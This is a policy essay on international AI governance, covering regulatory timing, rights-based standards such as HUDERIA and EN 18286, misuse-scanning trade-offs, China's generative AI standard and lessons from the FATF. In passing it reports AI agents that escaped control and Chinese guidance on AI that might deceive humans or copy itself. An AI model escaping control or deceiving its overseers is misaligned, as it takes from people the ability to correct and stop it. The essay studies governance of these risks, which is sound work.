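In *The case for targeted regulation* (October 2024), Anthropic urged governments to act within 18 months, warning that the chance to prevent risks proactively was closing fast. By the end of that period, in April 2026, the EU's first duties for developers of general-purpose models applied and California had passed a law on frontier AI, but no international AI treaty was in force. Governments could still write norms, and they issued more texts on frontier risks in the seven months after the deadline than in the year before it. But the first serious failure of control, the Hugging Face break-in, came about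 three months after the deadline, so governments had lost the chance to have international rules in place before it. Whether the warning was right depends on whether it meant that chance or the ability to write norms at all.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025. More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, before it became too late to intervene meaningfully. With less than a month left, governments have not done so. But campaigners are still asking for an agreement, and Guterres's deadline falls almost a year later.

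The UN panel was more careful in July, writing that the window for coordinated oversight "remains open". Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, a summary for UN News, added that it might not stay open for long. Such warnings lose force with repetition when nobody explains how to tell when the window has closed.

Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, governments have little reason to delay requiring incident reports, since they can revise the form later and will learn from the reports even if the first version is poor. They have more reason to wait before setting a permanent capability threshold or creating an inspectorate around one method of testing. The exception is a danger that nobody could reverse, such as the release of an open-weight model that helps people make biological weapons, because clear evidence might not arrive until there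 is an attack.

### Evidence that would settle it

The dispute will remain hard to settle while both sides talk about time in general. Governments could learn more by reviewing the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code each year and recording which provisions no longer fit the newest models. If only the numbers and test methods need changing, updating technical annexes could be enough to keep up with AI. The case for haste would be much stronger if basic duties stopped making sense, for example because agents act without any identifiable developer or user.

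Lock-in would make switching harder, and companies that have completed both versions of the OECD's questionnaire could report how much work the change required. Useful evidence on bargaining power would be yearly data on computing power and on the terms that smaller countries obtain from developers, including whether any of these countries wins the right to cut off a model in an emergency.

The political argument will get its first real test in 2027. The Global Dialogue meets in May and needs a new mandate to continue, and the Paris signatories still have to write their framework. If the Dialogue lapses and the framework is unfinished by the end of the year, with no new incident to revive interest, it will look as though governments missed an opportunity in the autumn of 2026. If both efforts continue through a year without such an incident, there was less reason to hurry than Guterres thought.

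## How human rights and democratic commitments are written into standards

The Paris signatories still have to write their common framework, and the technical details they choose will affect people's rights even if nobody mentions rights during the drafting. Governments can promise to respect equality or privacy in a single sentence, but inspectors need measurable criteria to check whether a company has kept that promise.

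### From a right to a test

Turning a commitment into a measurement takes several steps. For the hospital model that underrates heart attacks in women, a clause first has to name the right at stake. Article 10 of the Council of Europe's convention, for example, calls for AI activities to respect equality, "including gender equality". Someone then assesses how the model could violate that right and finds that women may wait too long for treatment. Engineers turn the finding into a technical requirement, perhaps that the share of heart attacks the model detects may differ by at most three percentage points between women and men. Testers measure the difference, and a regulator or court decides whether the hospital may use the model.

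Suppose a standard requires a model's detection rates for heart attacks in women and men to be within three percentage points of each other. Testers use the records of 1,000 women and 1,000 men who had heart attacks, and the model detects 85% of the women's and 92% of the men's. The gap is seven points, with a margin of error of about three, so the model fails. With only 100 patients of each sex, the margin of error would be about nine points, and the testers couldn't tell whether the gap exceeded the limit. The right to equality doesn't specify the limit or the number of patients, so somebody has to choose them.

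Democratic commitments are harder to measure. Testers can ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about when and where to vote, and count the wrong answers. Testing whether a recommendation system has narrowed public debate over five years is much harder, because nobody can observe the same country without the system.

### What seven international texts require

The main texts differ in whether they name rights and in what they ask anyone to do about them.

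| Text | Human rights | Democracy | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Yes | Yes | Non-binding; everyone who builds or runs AI should respect both |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Yes | Yes | Voluntary; developers should assess risks and can report how they do so |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes, as an issue to address | No | No specific duty |
| UN resolution 78/265 (2024) | Yes | No | Non-binding; states should stop using systems that cannot comply with human-rights law |
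| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes: "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" | Yes, in the same phrase | Binding on parties once in force; they must assess impacts, provide remedies and set up oversight |
| Call for Control (2026) | No, only "in line with international law" | No | Non-binding; companies should accept testing and independent evaluation |
| Paris Declaration (2026) | No; the nearest phrase is "protect citizens, businesses and institutions" | No | Voluntary; signatories promise common tests, disclosure and shutdown mechanisms |

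The convention covers the first and last steps by naming rights and requiring an independent body to oversee compliance, but it contains no technical requirements. Stoyanova reviewed the negotiating documents and found that the drafting process also weakened protection. The Paris signatories are working on the middle steps, tests and measurements, but have not named the rights that the tests should protect.

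The two most recent texts leave rights out, possibly because some signatories are not democracies. The President of the Republic of Finland lists Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates among the supporters of the Call for Control, and Bahrain also signed in Paris. But all three governments let the UN resolution pass without a vote in 2024, so they can evidently accept the phrase "human rights".

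The subject and the timing probably mattered more. Both groups were responding within months to AI agents that had escaped control, and they may have thought other texts already covered rights. International law includes the human-rights treaties, and the declaration published on the Government of the Netherlands' website builds on the Hiroshima process. Even so, the omission could lead engineers who design a common test of misuse safeguards around the Paris text alone to count only the dangerous requests a company catches, and ignore how many innocent users it investigates.

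### How HUDERIA works

The Council of Europe has written a method for the assessment step, called HUDERIA. Its Committee of Ministers approved the general method in February 2025 and a first set of checklists a year later. Both are in *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). Suppose a city wants a model that selects welfare claims for fraud checks.

City officials start with a risk analysis, recording what the model is for, which data it uses, how far staff can overrule it and whom it could affect. They look for conditions that make harm more likely, such as past discrimination in the welfare office or caseworkers with no training in the model. Then they list the rights at risk and rate each possible harm by how serious and how likely it is, how many people it would affect and for how long, and whether those people could return to their earlier situation. For example, a family that wrongly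 loses its benefits for two months can get the money back but might not be able to get its flat back.

HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining these ratings. A simple risk score multiplies severity by the number of people affected, so a small inconvenience for 10,000 claimants can outrank the wrongful imprisonment of one person. HUDERIA suggests considering both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many.

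Officials then decide whether the project should continue. They can end the assessment if the model is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, and should drop the model if it is incompatible with human rights. HUDERIA also includes "zero questions", such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better and whether the data are good enough. In this case, random checks by well-trained caseworkers might find nearly as much fraud as the model.

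If the risks are significant, officials next consult the people who may be affected, especially those who are most at risk or have little influence over the design. They should also consider what their own backgrounds might lead them to miss. A team whose members have never claimed benefits may not realise that many claimants have irregular incomes.

With this information, officials examine how each harm could happen and rate it again. They also look for combined effects, such as when other agencies use similar models on the same families. Finally, they write a plan that prioritizes avoiding harm, then reducing it, then restoring people's earlier situation, and only as a last resort compensating them. In the plan, they assign responsibility for each measure and, where appropriate, explain how people can seek a remedy. They repeat the assessment when the model, the law or the population changes.

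HUDERIA makes it harder to overlook a small group that suffers badly. However, it is not binding, users may skip parts of it, and the Council describes the checklists as neither best practice nor minimum standards. The detailed guidance on consultation was still unwritten in April 2026. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Incorporating Human Rights into AI Impact Assessments*, written with partners for the drafters, warned that no standardised process for such assessments was "truly accountable". HUDERIA does not require anyone else to check the result, so a city could assess its own model, approve it and publish nothing. An oversight body under the convention could fix this by demanding to see the assessment.

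HUDERIA also works best for a system with a known purpose. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer would have to choose a few to assess, and might miss the one that causes harm.

### What an ISO/IEC certificate proves

Two international standards also address AI's effects on people. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the way a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, keeps records and corrects problems. An independent auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives more detailed guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and society, but does not set requirements for certification.

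A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a procedure and follows it. Because the company chooses its own objectives and limits, the certificate doesn't show that a particular model detects heart attacks equally well in women and men.

The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for satisfying the AI Act's rules on quality management. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that this was partly because the standard and the Act define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which could include a missed sales target, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

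### The European committee and its first standard

The EU is relying on standards from JTC 21, a joint committee that two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. The Commission sends the two bodies a formal request listing the legal requirements to cover. Experts write a draft, the public can comment on it, and national standards bodies vote. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. AI systems that follow the harmonised standard are then presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

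National standards bodies appoint the experts, and it is hard to find out who employs them. The list of members doesn't include their employers. When participants use information that isn't in the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate the committee.

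The Commission replied that civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee, according to a questionnaire that JTC 21 launched in March 2025. This isn't a strong rebuttal, because the total combines very different groups, outsiders cannot open the platform that holds the answers, and a head count doesn't show who has time to write the drafts. The Commission holds no official figures on the committee's composition.

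Civil society still has some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays for part of this work, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but these grants cover standards on every subject, not only AI.

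The committee's first approved standard under the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management for companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June 2026. The standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) describes a mapping between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act's duties, so companies that already follow the ISO standard can reuse some of their work.

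The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 includes requirements to address risks to fundamental rights, health and safety. It also covers data management, changes to a system after release and reports of serious incidents. But the procedures for consulting people about their rights are in a two-page annex labelled "informative", the term standards bodies use for guidance. The final text may differ.

A quality-management standard can require a company to look for bias, record what it finds and assign someone to fix it, but the company still needs to know how much bias is too much. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality-management standard as one of the first building blocks of a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. That set has been delayed. EU legislators cited the "delayed preparation of standards" in the European Union's *Regulation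 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) as one reason for postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which leaves people affected by those systems waiting longer for protection.

### Who can take part

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) examined standards bodies more widely in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023). It gives the example of the early internet protocols, whose lack of built-in encryption made traffic easier to intercept and contributed to mass surveillance. Most web services have since moved to an encrypted protocol, which protects both political dissidents and bank customers. Engineers can therefore greatly strengthen or weaken privacy without any parliament passing a law.

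Few human-rights specialists take part in these decisions. Many participants work for large companies, which can afford to follow hundreds of projects for years. ISO and IEC admit only one member organisation per country, so a campaign group has to work through its national body. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lets governments object to a group's membership. Travel is expensive, and most detailed work is in English. By one estimate, women make up 15% of participants at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the largest forum for internet standards.

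AI standards have similar barriers. In early 2026 the German standards body DIN charged at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286 while it was open for public comment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that are part of EU law, but the Commission believes this applies only after it has cited a standard. A disability group can then demand access to the final text, but may have been unable to follow the discussions that shaped it.

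OHCHR recommends publishing working documents and participants' details, waiving fees, paying travel costs and assessing how a standard could affect human rights. It also wants standards bodies to monitor those effects after adoption and to give people a way to appeal. Openness alone may not be enough, because a trade union with one unpaid expert would struggle to match a company with ten full-time ones, even with full access to the documents. After the UN's Geneva meeting, civil-society groups and others asked for inclusion beyond "symbolic participation", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

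### Scanning 100 million conversations

Suppose a safety norm requires AI companies to scan 100 million conversations for dangerous misuse, such as attempts to make a biological weapon. Only 100 of the conversations are dangerous. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which sounds accurate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations | 90 | 10 |
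| Harmless conversations | About 100,000 | About 99.9 million |

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, because harmless conversations are so much more common. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, checking them all takes more than four years of full-time work.

The average can also hide discrimination. Suppose five million of the conversations are in a language the detector handles badly, and it wrongly flags 1% of them. Speakers of that language then account for half of the false flags but only 5% of the conversations. Even the 90% figure is uncertain, because nobody sees the dangerous conversations the detector misses. Testers have to plant known examples, which may be easier to spot than requests from someone trying to avoid detection.

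Like any monitoring a state requires, the scan needs a statute to pass the proportionality test. Preventing mass killing is a legitimate aim, but whether the scan is necessary depends on the alternatives. A narrower detector that looked only for help with weapons might catch 80 of the 100 dangerous conversations with 5,000 false flags. The broad detector would catch ten more but add 95,000 false flags. The model could also refuse dangerous requests, which identifies nobody, although a determined person could try another model. If refusals and a narrow detector together protect people nearly as well, the broad scan fails the test.

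If it passes, the balance of benefit and harm depends largely on what happens after a flag. A short delay before the model answers is a minor burden, even for 100,000 people. Sending 100,000 innocent people's conversations to the police would be very hard to justify. A single missed attack could kill thousands, so a government could reasonably accept many false flags, but their number is a reason to check flags carefully and not treat every flagged user as a suspect.

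The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to bulk surveillance in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* in 2021. It accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but found that Britain had violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government authorised the interception. This reasoning implies several safeguards for the scanning example.

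| Problem | Safeguard | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| The search could expand to other subjects | A statute that lists the permitted targets | Whether the detector looks for anything else |
| Almost all the conversations are harmless | Keep no copy or scan record of unflagged conversations | Storage logs |
| More than 99.9% of flags are wrong | A second check and a trained reviewer before any penalty or report | Share of correct flags at each stage |
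| Errors may fall mainly on one group | Separate limits on errors for each language | Published error rates |
| Police may want conversations for other investigations | Independent approval before a company hands anything over | Numbers of approvals and refusals |
| Users cannot contest a flag they don't know about | Notice once it is safe, and a right to appeal | Number of successful appeals |

The second check could help a lot. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the wrong ones, reviewers would see 81 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly one in 13 would be dangerous. That assumes the two checks make different mistakes, which is optimistic if both use similar models. The second check would also miss nine more dangerous conversations. Parliament should therefore make the scanning power expire unless the results show that it is still necessary.

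### Should engineers decide what a right requires?

The scanning norm needs a limit on false flags, just as the hospital needs a limit on the gap between women and men. Critics say technical committees shouldn't set such limits, because doing so means deciding how much privacy one person gives up for another's safety. Engineers have no special authority on that question, nobody elected them, and in JTC 21 the public cannot easily find out who pays them. OHCHR warns that delegating such decisions raises questions of democratic legitimacy, and notes that governments remain responsible for human rights even when they delegate.

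The Commission answers that elected legislators set the legal requirements and that it checks every standard before citing it. The European Parliament and national governments can object afterwards, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation. These are real controls, but they work poorly when the law is vague. The Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. If the law asks only for "appropriate" measures against bias, a limit of three points and a limit of ten might both pass.

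Defenders of the committees can also point out that companies would otherwise choose the limits alone. Courts could correct them, but usually only after someone had suffered harm and brought a case. Consumer groups and trade unions are at least represented in JTC 21, and few companies give them a similar role. This is a good argument for having a standard, but a weaker one for a standard that only requires a company to have a procedure, because the company then still chooses the limit.

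Legislators, or a regulator who answers to them, should set the limits that trade one person's rights against another's safety, and explain their reasons in public. Engineers should decide how to measure whether a system stays within those limits, and warn when a limit is technically impossible. The AI Act already allows something like this, since the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, although it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. In the hospital example, a regulator would set the three-point limit and the acceptable uncertainty, and a statistician could then calculate how many patients the test needs.

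## Does requiring democratic values help or block agreement?

Many governments do not answer to an elected parliament, and diplomats disagree about whether a safety norm should exclude them, or at least require them to promise to respect human rights and democracy.

Supporters of democratic conditions argue that governments could misuse a norm that tells developers to keep AI safe without saying which harms to prevent. A government could cite it when ordering chatbots to hide a massacre or report critics to the police. A commitment to rights would protect the norm from this misuse. Ernst Noorman, a Dutch ambassador, also argues that societies become less stable when governments erode rights, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025).

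Opponents of requiring democratic values point out that an engineered virus spreads as easily from a dictatorship as from a democracy, and that Chinese companies build some of the most capable models. If a clause about democracy keeps China out of an agreement, other countries lose a safeguard without anyone in China gaining a vote. Kerry and colleagues accept part of each argument. They expect like-minded allies to cooperate most deeply, but think limits on military AI depend on the United States and China, because no wider consensus is possible without them.

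The two sides often have different conditions in mind, either membership rules that keep some governments out of a forum or clauses in which governments promise to respect rights. Clauses exclude far fewer governments than membership rules do, because a government only has to make a promise. China, for example, has accepted rights clauses in the Bletchley Declaration and the UN resolution of March 2024. But a government can accept a clause and then ignore it.

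### What China's AI standard counts as unsafe

China's rules for generative AI are a good test of the claim that "safety" can mean censorship. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, sets basic requirements for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The Chinese word *anquan* in its title can mean either "safety" or "security". Its drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups.

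| Group | Risks | Examples | Overlap with Western frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system; harming the national image; promoting terrorism | Partial, mainly on terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | Large |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright; revealing trade secrets | Large |
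| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Breaching privacy; defamation; endangering health | Large |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong medical or financial answers | Large |

Many of the detailed requirements would look familiar to a European regulator. Companies need people's consent before training on their personal information, and must give users an easy way to opt out of training on what they type, for example in no more than four clicks. They must also disclose a service's limitations, accept complaints, and check models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

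The political risks are different, since an accurate answer about a famine or a corrupt official could harm the national image. The first group of risks also includes any other content that Chinese law prohibits. The suggested tests give the political risks more weight too. Under the standard, companies should keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but there is no minimum for privacy or copyright.

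Testers then put questions to the model, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on breaches of privacy, so a model that failed all 20 could still pass. A combined pass mark like this would be useless for biological weapons, where one detailed answer could cause a disaster.

To pass, a model must give politically acceptable answers about Chinese politics rather than refuse to discuss it. Companies must also test it on questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The standard's forerunner, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), allowed a model to refuse no more than 5% of such questions and told companies to guide it towards "positive" content.

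The 2024 document also comes closest to Western concerns about frontier models. It told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI helping with malware and biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no equivalent passage in its main requirements or risk list. Chinese officials still address loss of control and weapons in a separate governance framework from September 2025, but a company could meet the standard's requirements without testing for either.

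China's standard shows that a government can put censorship and real safety measures in the same document and call both "safety". This doesn't mean that only democracies should write safety norms, because precise wording can provide some of the protection that supporters of democratic conditions want. Chinese officials could count political filtering as compliance with an international text that asked for "safe and trustworthy" AI, but not with one that asked developers to test whether a model helps people make a listed pathogen.

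### Do smaller groups make stronger agreements?

The case for excluding reluctant governments has a long history in research on treaties. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) examined the finding that states usually keep their international promises, and suggested that many treaties were easy to keep. It measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

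Deeper agreements increase the temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. In their model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a country that cheats loses the other's cooperation for two periods, but a cut of more than about 37% fails even if the punishment is permanent. One possible response is to admit only states that will rarely want to cheat and let them set stricter rules. Downs and colleagues said they did not know whether states had to choose between deep agreements and broad membership.

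Starting with fewer members might produce a stricter rule. Suppose eleven governments each want new models to undergo a different whole number of weeks of outside testing, from one to eleven, and a majority vote sets one rule for all members. The rule is six weeks if everyone joins, but nine if only the five strictest governments do. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) proposes starting with the keenest states and admitting others in stages, which is roughly the argument for letting democracies go first.

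The trade-off between broad membership and strict commitments depends on everyone following the same rule, as Gilligan showed in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). If members can make different promises, strict governments can keep their nine weeks of testing while a newcomer accepts three. The newcomer's models then get some testing without reducing anyone else's. The Montreal Protocol likewise did not require all countries to reach the same level of ozone-depleting chemicals.

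Some AI norms can work when countries have different obligations, but others can't. Countries could have different deadlines for reporting an incident, and each report would still help. But a ban on releasing open-weight models that help people make biological weapons fails if one member has an exemption, because anyone can download the models released there.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) studied environmental treaties and found that monitoring and enforcement did not deter countries from joining, and offers of assistance attracted them, but more specific obligations reduced participation. Replacing democratic conditions with precise wording may therefore also deter some countries. Help with training evaluators might win some of them back.

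Trade agreements support the case for small groups better. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) estimated how much the GATT and its successor, the WTO, increased trade between members. Both had the largest effect when they had the fewest members, and less as more countries joined. They suggest this happened because decisions required consensus, which let any member block new rules and, under the GATT, rulings against itself. However, the GATT began when tariffs were very high and easy to cut, so its later rounds might have achieved less even with the same members. If the consensus rule did cause the decline, changing it could help as much as excluding countries.

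These studies are about willingness to cooperate, and none of them selects countries for being democratic. Democracy is a poor guide to willingness to cooperate on AI. The United States rejects international controls, while Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which analysts don't usually class as democracies, endorsed the Call for Control. A club that wanted strict testing would do better to choose members by whether they accept the tests than by whether they are democratic.

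### What happened when the Financial Action Task Force grew

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up to fight money laundering, is the best example of a small club whose rules spread. It began with 16 members, mostly rich democracies, and now lists 38 countries and territories, including China, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. It also works with nine regional bodies that extend its standards to most of the world. FATF suspended Russia in February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

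The founders did not require free elections when they admitted less democratic countries, but they kept their detailed standards. Most governments want to catch money launderers anyway, and fear of a dangerous AI model might create a similar shared interest. But access to American models is a weaker incentive than access to foreign banks, because a country that loses access to American models can often use Chinese ones.

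FATF's effect on rights is much less encouraging. In 2001 it adopted what is now Recommendation 8, to stop terrorists from raising money through charities. Banks responded by dropping many non-profit groups as customers, and some governments used the rule to restrict groups they disliked, according to *Suppression Laundering*, from the British security institute RUSI. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, criticised FATF for giving such governments "a veneer of legitimacy", according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

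FATF began reviewing these harms in 2021 and revised Recommendation 8 in 2023, according to its *Mitigating Unintended Consequences*. In June 2025 it added a procedure for identifying such harms while it follows up on countries with weak controls. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF welcomed this in *Key Outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary Impacting Civil Society*, because much of the documented suppression happens at that stage. But the Balkan Civil Society Development Network explains that non-profits can't start the procedure themselves, and that only FATF members, regional bodies and institutions such as the World Bank can.

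The group that wrote Recommendation 8 was made up mostly of democracies, but that did not prevent the damage. Limits in the original text might have done more, such as a statement of what governments could not do to charities in the recommendation's name and a way for charities to complain.

The same thing could happen with AI. A duty to detect users who want to build biological weapons is sensible, but a duty to detect "harmful" requests could also serve censorship. China's standard already directs companies to check what users type and to suspend service to those who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy" information. An international norm with similarly loose wording could make this look like good international practice.

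### Which norms need shared values

One way to sort norms is by whether two governments that disagree about political freedom would still agree that someone had broken the rule. They would probably agree about a model that explains how to make a virus more infectious, but might not about one that tells voters the president is corrupt.

| Norm | Need for shared values | Reason | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
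| Incident reporting | Low | Every government wants a warning about an escaped agent | A government might count criticism of its leaders as an incident |
| Tests for biological misuse | Low | An epidemic can reach any country | Catching a few dangerous users may mean monitoring everyone |
| Tests for cyber misuse | Low | Criminals attack networks everywhere | Some governments treat tools for evading censorship as cyber threats |
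| Ability to shut down a model | Low | No government gains from a model that nobody can stop | A ruler might shut down a model because critics use it |
| Election integrity | High | Governments must agree that voters can remove them | Wrong polling dates are easy to check, but unfair coverage isn't |
| Biometric surveillance | High | Governments must agree on what police may not do | Better accuracy prevents wrongful arrests but makes critics easier to track |
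| Content rules | High | Governments must agree on what people may say | Nearly all governments ban child sexual abuse images |

Cyber misuse is the most awkward of the norms rated low, because governments hack one another and may want the models criminals use to refuse requests that their own models accept. Without promising to stop hacking, governments could still agree on how to measure whether a model can break into a hospital's computer systems. Such a norm would make ordinary crime harder without restricting espionage.

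Being able to shut down a model is mainly an engineering requirement, but deciding when to do it is political. An international text could require developers to have a working shutdown mechanism and to record every official order to use it. These records might help outsiders distinguish a safety measure from censorship, though they wouldn't stop a dictator from ordering a shutdown.

Democracies don't always agree on the norms rated high. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany, while the US constitution generally protects it as speech, so the two countries would struggle to agree on what a chatbot may say about it. Content rules fit better in smaller groups of countries with similar laws, and many of these rules should probably remain national.

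Norms rated low must still protect rights, for example by limiting any monitoring to a fixed list of targets. If China or another government refused that limit, the others could agree on testing models and leave user monitoring out of the agreement.

### Whose rights count, and whose record

Some people outside the West object that rights language is selective. Aneja and Gupta, researchers at India's Digital Futures Lab, write that a "usual clique of Western nations" has dominated earlier forums. Rich countries tend to stress free expression and privacy, while many poorer governments put more weight on health, education and a share of the technology's benefits. A 1966 UN covenant, which China has ratified and the United States has signed but not ratified, recognizes these last three as human rights too.

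The objection is a good reason to include these rights, but not a reason to drop privacy or free expression. Governments don't always share their citizens' views on privacy and free expression, and the campaign coalitions at the UN's Geneva meeting wanted stronger commitments than governments would accept.

Democracies also break their own rules. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Democratic institutions made it possible to uncover the harm and compensate people, though they did not prevent it. A useful condition would therefore require independent oversight and a right to complain, which officials can check, as well as a declaration of democratic values.

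### The Freedom Online Coalition's two kinds of partner

The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, is the closest to a club based on these values. It had 32 members when it published its *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2020), and 42 by December 2024, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Freedom Online Coalition issues joint statement* (2024). In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* gave the membership as 41 in July 2026.

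The coalition's second general statement on AI, the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), goes further on surveillance than most safety texts. It asks governments and companies not to develop, use or export AI systems that people can predictably use to undermine human rights. It also includes familiar safety measures, such as independent evaluation in high-risk settings, shared reporting of misuse, and proof that developers can deactivate a system that causes unforeseen harm.

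Only 24 members signed, along with Taiwan as an observer. Neither the United States nor any African country signed. Georgia signed a year after its parliament required many foreign-funded campaign groups to register as serving a foreign power's interests. Even in this group, members with shared values did not all agree, and membership did not prove that a government upheld those values.

Nine of the signatories, including Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, later joined the Call for Control, which doesn't mention human rights. They asked for incident reporting and independent evaluation in both texts, first with other coalition members and then with the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. These governments evidently see no contradiction in working with both groups. But the narrower safety text could attract the money and staff while the commitments on surveillance go unfulfilled.

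### What to look for in the next few years

If the governments behind the Call for Control published their drafts, outsiders could see whether anyone removed a reference to human rights and who asked for the removal.

Researchers could also compare what forums with and without a democratic condition produce on the same subject. Common tests for frontier models are a goal of both Macron's planned platform for democracies and the Paris signatories, who include Bahrain. If the democracies agree on pass marks and access for evaluators while the Paris signatories produce only general advice, the case for requiring shared values becomes stronger. If both produce similar tests, the democratic condition has excluded countries for little gain.

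Misuse of the norms will take longer to detect. Campaign groups documented the harm from Recommendation 8 by tracking new national laws and the charities they affected. They could do the same for AI by recording each time a government cites an international safety text to justify monitoring users, blocking a model or punishing speech. If governments mostly cite vague clauses, negotiators should write narrower ones. If governments abuse precise clauses just as often, better wording won't be enough, and the case for choosing partners more carefully will be much stronger.

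## How shared norms are enforced, and what enforcement does to rights

The Financial Action Task Force's Recommendation 8 hurt charities because banks and regulators acted on it. If everyone had ignored it, charities would have kept their bank accounts, including any that were funding terrorists. Enforcing an AI safety norm poses the same difficulty, because enforcement makes the norm useful but also gives someone power over companies and their users. Governments can enforce a norm through publicity, government purchasing, market access, domestic law, export controls or international inspection.

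### Did companies keep their promises?

Publicity is the weakest of these methods. A company that breaks a public promise risks embarrassment only if somebody checks, as with the Hiroshima reports.

The most detailed check covers eight promises that AI companies made to the White House from July 2023, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had kept them. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

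The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple, which joined a year late, scored 13%. Every company described what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. The worst results were for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero on this promise and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores fit only the lower figure.)

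A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures private. High scores can also mislead. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because half the companies made no image or audio models and passed automatically. The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the promises better.

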